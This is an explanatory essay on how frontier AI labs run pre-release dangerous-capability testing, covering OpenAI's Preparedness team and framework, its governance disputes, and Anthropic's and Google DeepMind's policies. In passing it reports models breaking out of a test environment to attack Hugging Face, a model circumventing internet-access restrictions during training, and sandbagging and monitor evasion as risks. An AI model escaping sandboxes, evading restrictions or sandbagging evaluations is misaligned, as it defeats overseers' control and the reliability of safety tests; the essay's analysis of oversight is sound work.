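# Preparedness teams at frontier AI labs and the use of dry runs before a release

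## What a preparedness team is for

A preparedness team is a group inside an AI company that tests new models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe and reports the results to the people who decide whether to release them. The name comes from OpenAI, which announced its Preparedness team in October 2023. Other developers have people doing the same work under other names, and "preparedness function" is a convenient term for all of them. Outsiders do some of the testing, but the companies that build the models still do much of it, as Kumari noted in late 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

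Preparedness teams focus on frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023, and its Astra is one in 2026. In announcing its Preparedness team, OpenAI used the term more narrowly, for models that "will exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". In that sense, a frontier model is always the next one, so nobody has yet seen how the public will use or abuse it, and the last model's safety record is only a rough guide.

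### Which abilities, and why before release

A preparedness team deals with catastrophic risks, which exclude most of what can go wrong with a chatbot. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of its team's written policy, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could result in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage or in the severe harm or death of many people. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept the economic threshold but changed the human one to the death or grave injury of thousands of people.

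Under the 2025 version, an ability must meet four conditions besides severity to be on the list. There must be a plausible causal path from the ability to the harm, and a way to measure the ability. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy once it has happened.

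That last condition explains most of the insistence on testing before release. OpenAI usually learns about safety through "iterative deployment", which means releasing models carefully, watching what people do with them, and fixing what turns up. This is a reasonable way to find out that a model gives bad legal advice, but a terrible way to find out that it can help someone make a pathogen. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk he gave as the team's first head, Madry (2023) warned that a company that one day finds its model doing "some very bad stuff" may be too late to do anything about it. He still valued iterative deployment, because some dangers would not occur to anyone "sitting in the room and thinking deeply".

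Three areas met OpenAI's conditions in 2025:

- **Biology and chemistry.** A model that speeds up research on cures can also lower the barriers to making a weapon.
- **Cybersecurity.** A model that finds flaws so that defenders can repair them can find the same flaws for an attacker. OpenAI added a worry about its own house: a model able to get past sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.
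- **AI self-improvement.** Models that do AI research could speed up progress until new dangers appear faster than the company's checks can find them.

Other developers have similar lists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour as the primary domains for safeguards on frontier models.

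Because OpenAI requires measurability for its first list, it puts some worrying abilities on a second list of "research categories", which it studies but does not hold to the same formal thresholds. One of these is sandbagging, a model's tendency to perform differently on a test than in real use. Sandbagging affects whether anyone can trust the tests in the first list.

### Evaluations, thresholds and versions of a model

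An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, run under set conditions so that testers can compare the results with a baseline. In a typical one, sketched by OpenAI in 2023, biologists with doctorates try to write instructions for producing a dangerous biological agent, some with only a search engine and others with a search engine and a GPT model. If the second group does no better, the model has added nothing beyond what a search engine offers. The same document describes evaluations that need far fewer people, such as hard multiple-choice questions drawn from professional hackers' write-ups. A computer can run these questions overnight, while the biologist test takes longer to arrange because someone has to recruit and schedule the participants.

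A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which the company's policy requires extra safeguards. OpenAI sets two in each area, High and Critical.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
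| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Automates AI research fully; one sign would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

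A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Writing these rules down beforehand means nobody has to invent a standard after an awkward result, with a launch approaching. A UK government paper on emerging safety processes for frontier AI describes the same practice of specifying thresholds in advance, committing to particular safeguards at each, and being prepared to pause if the safeguards are missing.

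Thresholds describe what a model *can* do, but it may do less when a tester first asks, either because it refuses or because the question was clumsy. *Elicitation* is the work of drawing out the most a model can do, by writing better prompts, giving it tools, removing its refusals or fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrow task). In 2023 OpenAI committed to testing versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards, to approximate the "worst known case". In a hypothetical scenario from the same document, the team discovers a much more effective prompting technique and, for that reason alone, revises its forecast and now expects the next model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months.

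It is harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability than to show that it has one. Completing a dangerous task more or less settles the question, but a failure is only as informative as the testers' efforts to make the model succeed. Madry told his staff that they had better be very confident before declaring that a risk is not yet real. A launch usually depends on that finding, and the testing needed to support it takes time.

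Two further terms describe which version of a model is being tested. A *checkpoint* is a version saved at some point in the model's training. Testers might, for example, give the biology questions to a checkpoint from halfway through. OpenAI planned to run evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. A *release candidate* is the version that the company intends to release. Before the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, for instance, the release candidate was the version that OpenAI meant to put into ChatGPT, and the team had already tested an earlier version under the same name.

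The two versions can differ in safeguards, and also in ability because training continued in between. The 2023 policy called for running the same evaluations on a model without its safety measures and on a model with them. Testers can do much of the first set early, but they can't finish the second until those measures exist.

### The founding of the team

This kind of testing began before the team existed. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside experts acting as attackers ("red-teamers") tested its abilities in weapons development, cyberattacks and self-replication. OpenAI (2023) reported the results in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit that autumn. The red-teamers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about weapons and found that it shortened the research by several hours in some cases, though access to it was not enough on its own for anyone to build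 a weapon. Cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building exploits for them. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft board then reviewed the deployment.

In October 2023, OpenAI added a permanent team to do this work. The company had joined other laboratories in making voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July, and the British summit on frontier risks was about to begin. OpenAI chose Aleksander Madry (also spelled Mądry), a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the team. According to the technology news site DIGIT, he directed the university's Centre for Deployable Machine Learning, was on leave from it, and had been on OpenAI's full-time staff for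 about six months. The team's first two openings were for a researcher on national security threats and a research engineer.

OpenAI said it created the team to answer three questions. How dangerous are frontier systems when people misuse them, now and in the future? How can the company build a sound framework for monitoring, evaluating, predicting and protecting against dangerous capabilities? If someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model and let whoever has them run it), what could they do with them? Only the first question is mainly about testing. Because of the other two, the team was also responsible for forecasts, a written policy and part of the case for tighter security.

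In the announcement, OpenAI named four areas of risk: persuasion tailored to individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model that can copy itself and keep itself running. It also promised a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which it published that December as the *Preparedness Framework*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, dates the idea of such policies to 2023 and counts twelve developers that had published one by 2025. Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI avoided that name, reasoning that better algorithms can make abilities jump without a large increase in scale.

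Mądry wanted the team to replace speculation with measurement. He told a United States Senate forum that the aim was to move discussion of catastrophic risk "beyond hypothetical scenarios" (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023). In his talk three days later, he conceded that there was "not that much science in this space yet".

The list of risks was also unsettled. OpenAI ran a public contest, the Preparedness Challenge, to find dangers it had overlooked, and offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. It received hundreds of submissions, on subjects from tampering with a patient's medication to setting off a financial crisis, and about 70 per cent of entrants stressed persuasion. By 2025 neither of the framework's two lists included persuasion, though OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has since included "harmful manipulation" among its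 risk tiers.

### How its task differed from that of its neighbours

OpenAI already had people working on safety. An older division dealt with concrete harms such as racial bias and misinformation, according to a July 2024 *Washington Post* report republished by the Sun Journal. A team called Safety Systems worked on making the company's best models safe to deploy. A newer team, Superalignment, was formed in July 2023 to work on the long-range problem of ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people would act as people intend. OpenAI had promised the team four years and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

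Madry placed Preparedness between Safety Systems and Superalignment. He said Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's products, Superalignment about bad AIs doing bad things to people, and Preparedness about "bad people doing bad things with AI" and how that would change over time. This description doesn't clearly separate Preparedness from Safety Systems, since both deal with human wrongdoers. The SiliconANGLE article *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) separated the teams more clearly, by the models they covered: current products for Safety Systems, frontier models for Preparedness, and superintelligent models for Superalignment. That division also fits Preparedness's emphasis on forecasting.

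The distinction is still a bit too neat, because autonomous replication was on the Preparedness list from the start, and a model that replicates itself without permission is clearly a bad AI. In practice, the teams differed in what they had to produce. Preparedness had to give the company a periodic judgement of how dangerous its newest models were, which fed into decisions on release. The arrangement changed in 2024, when OpenAI dispersed Superalignment. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report, which OpenAI disputes, that the company disbanded Preparedness in July 2026.

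### Fitting the tests in before a launch

A preparedness team needs the release candidate to judge a new model, but the candidate is ready late because training and work on safeguards can continue almost until launch. Company leaders often set the launch date early, so a delay in development leaves less time for testing unless someone moves the launch. Frequent releases add to the time pressure. In 2025 OpenAI observed that it could develop and deploy better models more often than ever, and concluded that it needed automated evaluations that could keep up, with occasional slower, deeper studies to check them.

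An assessment of a model's capabilities can change within a few weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reported that evaluations over the past few days, together with expert assessments, had left the company unable to rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI kept testing and, by the time it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September, had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

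A company can postpone the release date. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described safety reviews at each stage from training to deployment and acknowledged that it holds models back when it needs more time. If the company keeps the date, the remaining option is to do as much as possible before the model arrives.

A *dry run* is a rehearsal of the evaluation process before the release candidate is available. The testers check that their tasks, software, human evaluators and reporting steps are ready, so that the real tests can begin as soon as they have the model. OpenAI's 2023 policy called for "safety drills" at least yearly, but those are rehearsals of the company's response to an emergency.

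There is little public evidence on dry runs, and most of it comes from one reported case, the launch of GPT-4o. The *Washington Post*'s account of the rehearsals came from one anonymous representative of the preparedness team. Other coverage, such as the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, appears to retell the *Post*'s report.

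## OpenAI's Preparedness team: duties, reporting lines and reorganisations

In the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, OpenAI first set out who had the authority to delay a launch because of test results. The framework gave the Preparedness team many duties but left the decisions to other people.

### Duties under the 2023 framework

The team's central task was to keep a scorecard. OpenAI planned it as a table with a row for each area of risk. Each row would grade the model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, once without its safety measures ("pre-mitigation") and once with them ("post-mitigation"). In a made-up example, a model's grade for persuasion is medium before mitigation and low after.

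OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation grades were medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if those grades were high or lower. A pre-mitigation grade of high also called for tighter security, because a thief who copied the model could run it without the safeguards.

To fill in the scorecard, the team designed and ran evaluations and gathered what other groups at the company had learned from red-teaming and from watching people misuse existing products. OpenAI also wanted the team to forecast risks by studying how dangerous abilities grew with scale, and to send an early warning when it expected a grade to rise. Some protections, such as better security against theft, take so long to build that a warning would be too late if it came only when the dangerous model arrived.

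The scorecard had a row for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI admitted that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made the team responsible for noticing what was missing. To add a category or move the boundary between two grades, the team had to write out the new wording and summarise the evidence for and against the change. OpenAI called the boundaries speculative at that stage.

The team reported all of this monthly to the company's advisers, executives and directors, along with any protective steps it recommended. A monthly report has an advantage over one due before a launch because nobody has to decide that there is something to report, and often no release date is at stake. The team also had to manage safety drills and help arrange outside audits. This was a lot of work for a group that had advertised its first two openings less than two months earlier.

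### The chain from the team to the board

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a committee of staff from across OpenAI that reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. Its chair sends the recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person they designate, who makes the decision. The board of directors can reverse the decision.

OpenAI illustrated the reporting chain with an imaginary case. A newly trained model turns out to be highly persuasive, and the team's monthly report raises its pre-mitigation grade to high. The SAG chair accepts the evidence. The company then can't release the model until safety measures bring the grade down to medium, and it has to keep foreign disinformation groups from stealing the model. The team asks colleagues which measures would work and writes a plan. The SAG agrees to it, and the chair takes it to leadership, which accepts both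 the grade and the plan. The board has the same documents and lets the decision stand. The team keeps testing until the release, and an outside auditor checks the result if the company can find a qualified one.

Everyone agrees in this story, so it doesn't show what happens in a dispute. But leadership accepted the grade as well as the plan, and OpenAI listed scorecard changes among the things the SAG chair would send up for a final decision. An executive who disagreed with the team could therefore dispute the finding itself, and if that succeeded, the ban on deployment would not apply. On paper, the team could only start a process that might end in leadership or the board blocking something, although SiliconANGLE had credited it in a 2023 headline with the "power to block high-risk developments".

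The SAG couldn't block anything either. In a parenthesis near the end of the framework, OpenAI stated that leadership could also make decisions without the SAG's participation, because the group did not have "the ability to 'filibuster'". It seems reasonable that a committee should not be able to stop a launch by never finishing its review, but the wording is much broader than that. It also covers releasing a model that the SAG has not looked at, or shutting something down at once without waiting for a meeting.

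OpenAI's leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Membership rotates yearly, though leadership can reappoint people for continuity. OpenAI asked the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible without compromising safety, and to treat a pause as the last resort.

This leaves the board as the only body in the chain that can overrule leadership. The board's strength was in some doubt when the framework appeared. A month earlier, it had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version, said that recent events had "emphasized the importance of good governance". The board's right to reverse decisions is of little use if it doesn't hear about them in time. The framework was fairly strong on this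 point, because OpenAI promised to send the board the relevant documents without being asked.

### What version 2 changed

In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) still listed the Preparedness team separately from its other safety teams. Two months later it published the second version of the framework. Appendix B, on decision-making, covers the SAG, leadership and the board, but no longer includes the Preparedness team among the parties. The Preparedness team could ask for an urgent review (the "fast track") under the 2023 version, but the 2025 version gives that right to an unspecified "we".

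| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness team | Runs evaluations, keeps the scorecard, forecasts and reports | Not listed in Appendix B |
| Regular reporting | Monthly, to the SAG, leadership and the board | To the SAG, for each deployment the framework covers |
| SAG's task | Assesses the cases it receives and recommends action | Also oversees the whole framework, together with the head of the safety organisation |
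| Choice of SAG members | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Leadership | Decides | Decides, and accepts any remaining risk |
| Board | Receives documents without asking; may reverse decisions | Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports; the board may reverse decisions |

Some of these changes are improvements. OpenAI now states that leadership makes the "go/no-go" decision on a deployment and accepts any risk that remains after safeguards, which makes it clearer whom to hold responsible. The SAG now also approves the company's accounts of how each danger could arise, settles doubts about which models the framework covers, and can ask for further research or outside opinions. Employees can request a summary of test results and of the SAG's recommendations, subject to limits on sensitive information.

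Most of the removed provisions governed what the board is told and when. The monthly report is gone, and so is the promise to send documents without being asked. A director who wants to know about a danger between launches now has to think to ask about it. The clause that lets leadership act without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has almost the same wording as before.

Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI created the board's committee in May 2024, with Altman and company staff, including Mądry, among its members. By September Altman had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on the board, had become its chair. These changes made the committee somewhat more plausible as a check on the chief executive.

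### The heads of the team

Aleksander Mądry led the team for about nine months before OpenAI moved him in July 2024 without a public announcement. According to Obsolete, the news site The Information reported that he went to work on AI reasoning days before a group of senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company. An unnamed former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". That is one person's view, but a team that can only advise depends heavily on whether executives listen to its head, which the written rules can't guarantee.

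Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the Preparedness team, with Tejal Patwardhan managing it day to day. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he had stepped down three weeks earlier and become an "intern" on a healthcare team. OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework the next day. A spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing it.

In the spring of 2025, the same spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had brought all governance of this work under the SAG, which Sandhini Agarwal had been leading for two months. The spokesperson also said that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

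OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, about ten months after Candela left.

### The dispute of August 2026

The next reorganisation started at a more senior level. On 11 July 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also described Heidecke's replacement as an executive in charge of both.

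In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the newspaper also reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, divided by subject, and that the company called this streamlining ahead of a stock market listing. The timing drew attention because, some weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

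An OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat and other outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

The two accounts overlap considerably. Constantin notes that nobody disputes that OpenAI divided the work among senior people by subject. The subjects OpenAI named are the three areas on its 2025 list of tracked risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job over the change. By 18 August the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report, and OpenAI had named the executive responsible for the first time.

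OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether these people still form a team. Both accounts could be accurate if the same specialists do the same work under a common boss but no longer sit in one unit with its own head. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know whether Preparedness still has a head and a staff, and whether anyone writes a joint assessment of a new model across all three areas. The spokesperson placed Jain directly above the subject leaders and did not mention a head of Preparedness, although OpenAI had hired one six months earlier. That structure looks closer to the newspaper's account than to the plain meaning of "not disbanded".

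The many news reports add little to the evidence. Reports such as *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relied on the *Financial Times*, and Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Later, in October, Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* described upheaval in the wider safety organisation, including Heidecke's exit and the dismissal of three researchers over sensitive information.

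### One team, or specialists inside development

The dispute over a word reflects a choice about how to organise preparedness work. A company can give the work to one team, which has a complete view and some distance from product work, or it can place specialists among the people who build the models.

One argument for a single team is that the risks are connected. A model that is good at breaking into computers may also be able to defeat the systems that monitor it, which would undermine the tests for every other danger. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its risk categories were likely to interact. Three subject leaders could each reach a defensible conclusion about their own area while nobody considers how the risks combine. Jain, who oversees all three, could do that, but she would also be running the rest of safety.

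When safety work is divided by subject, no one is clearly responsible for a risk that falls outside biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. In 2023 OpenAI addressed this by making the search for such risks an explicit duty of the Preparedness team. A dedicated team is also easier to hold to its promises. One former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures had been so compartmentalised that they "could never really tell what we had promised".

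Testers on a separate team also report to a manager who has no product to ship. If they worked for the launch manager, they would have to bring bad news to someone who wants the launch to happen. Both managers still work for the same chief executive, so the testers' independence is limited.

The case for embedding specialists with developers is stronger than the word "streamlining" suggests. Specialists who are present during training see new abilities when they first appear and know which change to the method probably caused them. This often makes them better able to find the limits of what a model can do. A separate team that waits for the finished model has less time and starts out knowing less about it. Biology and cybersecurity also need quite different experts, who may gain more from working with developers than with each other.

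In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI explained that its models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards, but that this was about to change. It would then need reliable safeguards, which required "a new level of planning and coordination across the company", beyond what measuring capabilities takes. Until models become dangerous, a testing team's main job is to confirm that they are weak. After that, most of the work is building protections, and the people who can build them are spread across the company.

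The incidents of 2026 also support the case for embedded specialists. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment, and a later model got around restrictions on its internet access during training. None of these models was awaiting a release decision, so a team that concentrated on the release candidate would have become involved only after each incident.

Both incidents appear in the most prominent criticism of OpenAI's safety work so far, an essay in *The Atlantic* by David Robinson, who resigned from the company in October 2026 after more than three years there. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reports in *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and supervised the safety reports for 12 major launches.

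Robinson criticised OpenAI's pace and attitude. In a passage quoted by Mint, he wrote that as OpenAI sprints between launches "it is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He objected in particular to iterative deployment. He argued, according to Globes, that trial and error more or less guarantees some failures, and that these become more serious as models become more capable, until one may allow no second attempt. His example was the model that got around its internet restrictions. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff.

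He wanted AI companies to borrow from nuclear power and aviation, which have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He also called for new science to ensure that capable models behave safely when nobody is watching. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed to fight for a change of outlook, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

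OpenAI answered that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. In a statement quoted by Mint, the company said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Embedded specialists are meant to catch problems during training, so this reply is also a defence of integration.

Robinson's essay supports a dedicated team only indirectly. The nuclear comparison favours having a second group check work it did not do, as a form of redundancy. But Robinson worked at a company with written thresholds, an advisory group and published safety reports, and still thought it was not careful enough. If he is right about the pace, a separate team would be rushed too. Taken together, the two cases probably favour keeping specialists close to development and giving someone outside it the duty and the time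 to combine their findings. The August statement shows that OpenAI has the specialists, but it names no one responsible for combining their findings, unless that is Jain's job.

### Whether the advisers should have a veto

Both designs leave the final decision with leadership, and some critics think this is the real weakness. In *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Akash (2024) largely approved of the framework's first version but recommended giving the SAG chair and the head of Preparedness a veto over models.

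The argument starts from the incentives of the people who decide on a launch. They also answer for revenue and for keeping up with competitors, so they feel the effects of a delay at once, while the harm from a wrong release falls mostly on other people and may come much later. A conscientious executive can weigh the two honestly, but a safeguard that depends on having one is weak. A mistaken release is also harder to correct than a mistaken veto, which loses some weeks of sales and can be reversed after further testing. The release may be impossible to correct, and OpenAI uses irreversibility to decide which risks belong on its list. The board's power to reverse a decision is a poor substitute for a veto, because directors may have to act after the public already has the model.

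OpenAI's structure reflects the view that one responsible executive should take advice, decide, and answer to the board, without advisers having a veto. The reasons go beyond a wish to ship products. Test scores rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes this as a holistic judgement on all the available evidence, and someone has to make it while the evidence is incomplete. An adviser with a veto would be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay, so the safest choice for the adviser would always be to refuse or ask for another study. The executive, meanwhile, would be accountable for a company that he or she did not fully control. A veto could also make the advice less candid. If a grade of "high" let one colleague stop a launch, executives would have more reason to dispute the grade and to appoint people who rarely give it.

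A SAG veto would be vulnerable because leadership chooses the SAG's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms. At the next rotation, an executive blocked by a veto could replace the person who used it. The veto would be much stronger if the board appointed its holder, but in version 2 OpenAI dropped even its promise to consult the board. A milder remedy would leave the decision with executives but require them to send written reasons directly to the board whenever they overrule the SAG. OpenAI already commits to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, but version 2 doesn't require leadership to explain why it rejected them.

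## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs organise the work

Other companies do preparedness work without using the name. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind test for much the same dangers as OpenAI and have similar written policies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, an early analysis of these policies, METR (then called ARC Evals) helped Anthropic write the first one in 2023 and published an outline of what such a policy should contain. OpenAI's framework, published that December, had a similar structure.

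These policies are most alike in the dangers and thresholds they list, and differ more in who may approve a release, who must be told about it, and how much of this the company is willing to publish.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, makes a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) responsible for carrying it out. The RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models on the basis of the company's risk assessments. The RSO also checks major contracts against the policy, ensures the work has enough resources, proposes changes to the policy, and decides how to interpret unclear wording.

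The main document the RSO receives is the Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's models taken together. Anthropic's subject specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then criticise it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the company's directors.

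At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides. Anthropic asks for approval from both the chief executive and the RSO, so on a plain reading the RSO can refuse. This is close to the veto Akash wanted for OpenAI's advisers, though here too the chief executive might be able to replace an RSO who used it. Anthropic's policy does not specify who appoints the RSO, who can dismiss them, or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree.

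The RSO also holds an unusual combination of powers. The same person interprets the rules, proposes changes to them, approves decisions under them and receives complaints that the company has broken them. This makes one person clearly accountable, but complaints about the RSO's own judgement need to go to someone else. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, staff could send anonymous reports to the RSO. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave staff a choice of recipients and added a way to ask informally about a possible breach. The choices include at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the RSO's conduct. The board also gets a quarterly account of all such reports, whether or not an investigation confirmed them.

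### Red-teaming and stress-testing at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy names three targets for adversarial work: the safeguards, the methods for auditing a model, and the written case for safety. It does not list testing teams.

Red-teamers test the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts or tricks that get a model past its restrictions. Anthropic already runs a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it wants its internal red-teaming to become better at this than all the programme's participants combined. It also plans to red-team its alignment assessments, which examine how Claude tends to behave. Trying to fool the audits would test whether the auditing methods work, and would make an audit that finds nothing wrong more convincing.

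Anthropic tests the written case by asking colleagues to review a draft Risk Report for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The authors may revise the report in response, but the comments also go with it to the people who approve it, so someone with more authority should still read any criticism that the authors reject. The value of this review depends on who the reviewers are, and Anthropic does not require them to come from outside the group that did the testing.

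Companies have considerable discretion over how much testing to do. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* reported that the company had run most of the evaluations itself, with some outside testers. For biology and chemistry it used only automated tests. It did no expert red-teaming and ran no uplift trials (experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task), because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable in this area than an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic cited additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model. Anthropic may well be right, but human experts could have helped to check its judgement.

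### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed what the company must do when tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under version 2, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, so such a result automatically required it to have those safeguards in place before going ahead. Anthropic now separates the protections it plans to provide on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and it no longer promises to provide the second set alone.

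Anthropic argues that the danger to the public comes from all developers together, so if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the newest models. It still commits to delaying development or deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a good case for their safety, and its own protections fall short of theirs.

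The argument about competition has some force, but the conditions will be hard to meet. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. If every developer reasons the same way, each can cite the others as its reason for continuing. For the people who run the tests, a bad result now starts a discussion of risks and benefits, and the outcome depends more on who takes part. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but this is much weaker than a promise to pause.

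Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with other developers' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. In other cases, they receive the report only after the decision.

Version 3 also changed the reports:

- **Risk Reports** appear every three to six months. They cover all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, including any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They have to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The previous version had separate reports on capabilities and safeguards.
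- **Frontier Safety Roadmaps** set public goals for improving security, safeguards and other protections. Anthropic grades its own progress but does not treat the goals as firm commitments.

Each new model still comes with a system card that explains how the model changes the latest Risk Report. Because the Risk Report is not tied to launches, it can be written without the pressure of a release date, but most launches then fall between two reports. The RSO must approve relevant deployments whenever they happen. The policy requires internal criticism, joint approval and notice to the board, in that sequence, only for the Risk Report, and not for the analysis Anthropic publishes when a model released between reports is significantly more capable than its predecessors.

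Outside review is compulsory only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. According to the July system card, neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 had crossed the research threshold, so neither triggered the requirement. Since version 3.2, in April, the trust has been able to request a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments may therefore arrive too late to affect the decision, though Anthropic wants reviews eventually to be finished before the board sees the report.

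Employees could also object. Anthropic used to promise the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. Since July, it has promised it to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. About once a year, a third party also checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

### Google DeepMind's review bodies

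Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, describes tests in detail but gives little detail about the people involved. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment and compares the results with "critical capability levels", its term for thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. If a model reaches either kind of level, Google DeepMind releases it externally only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. For the highest levels, the reviewers also need a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

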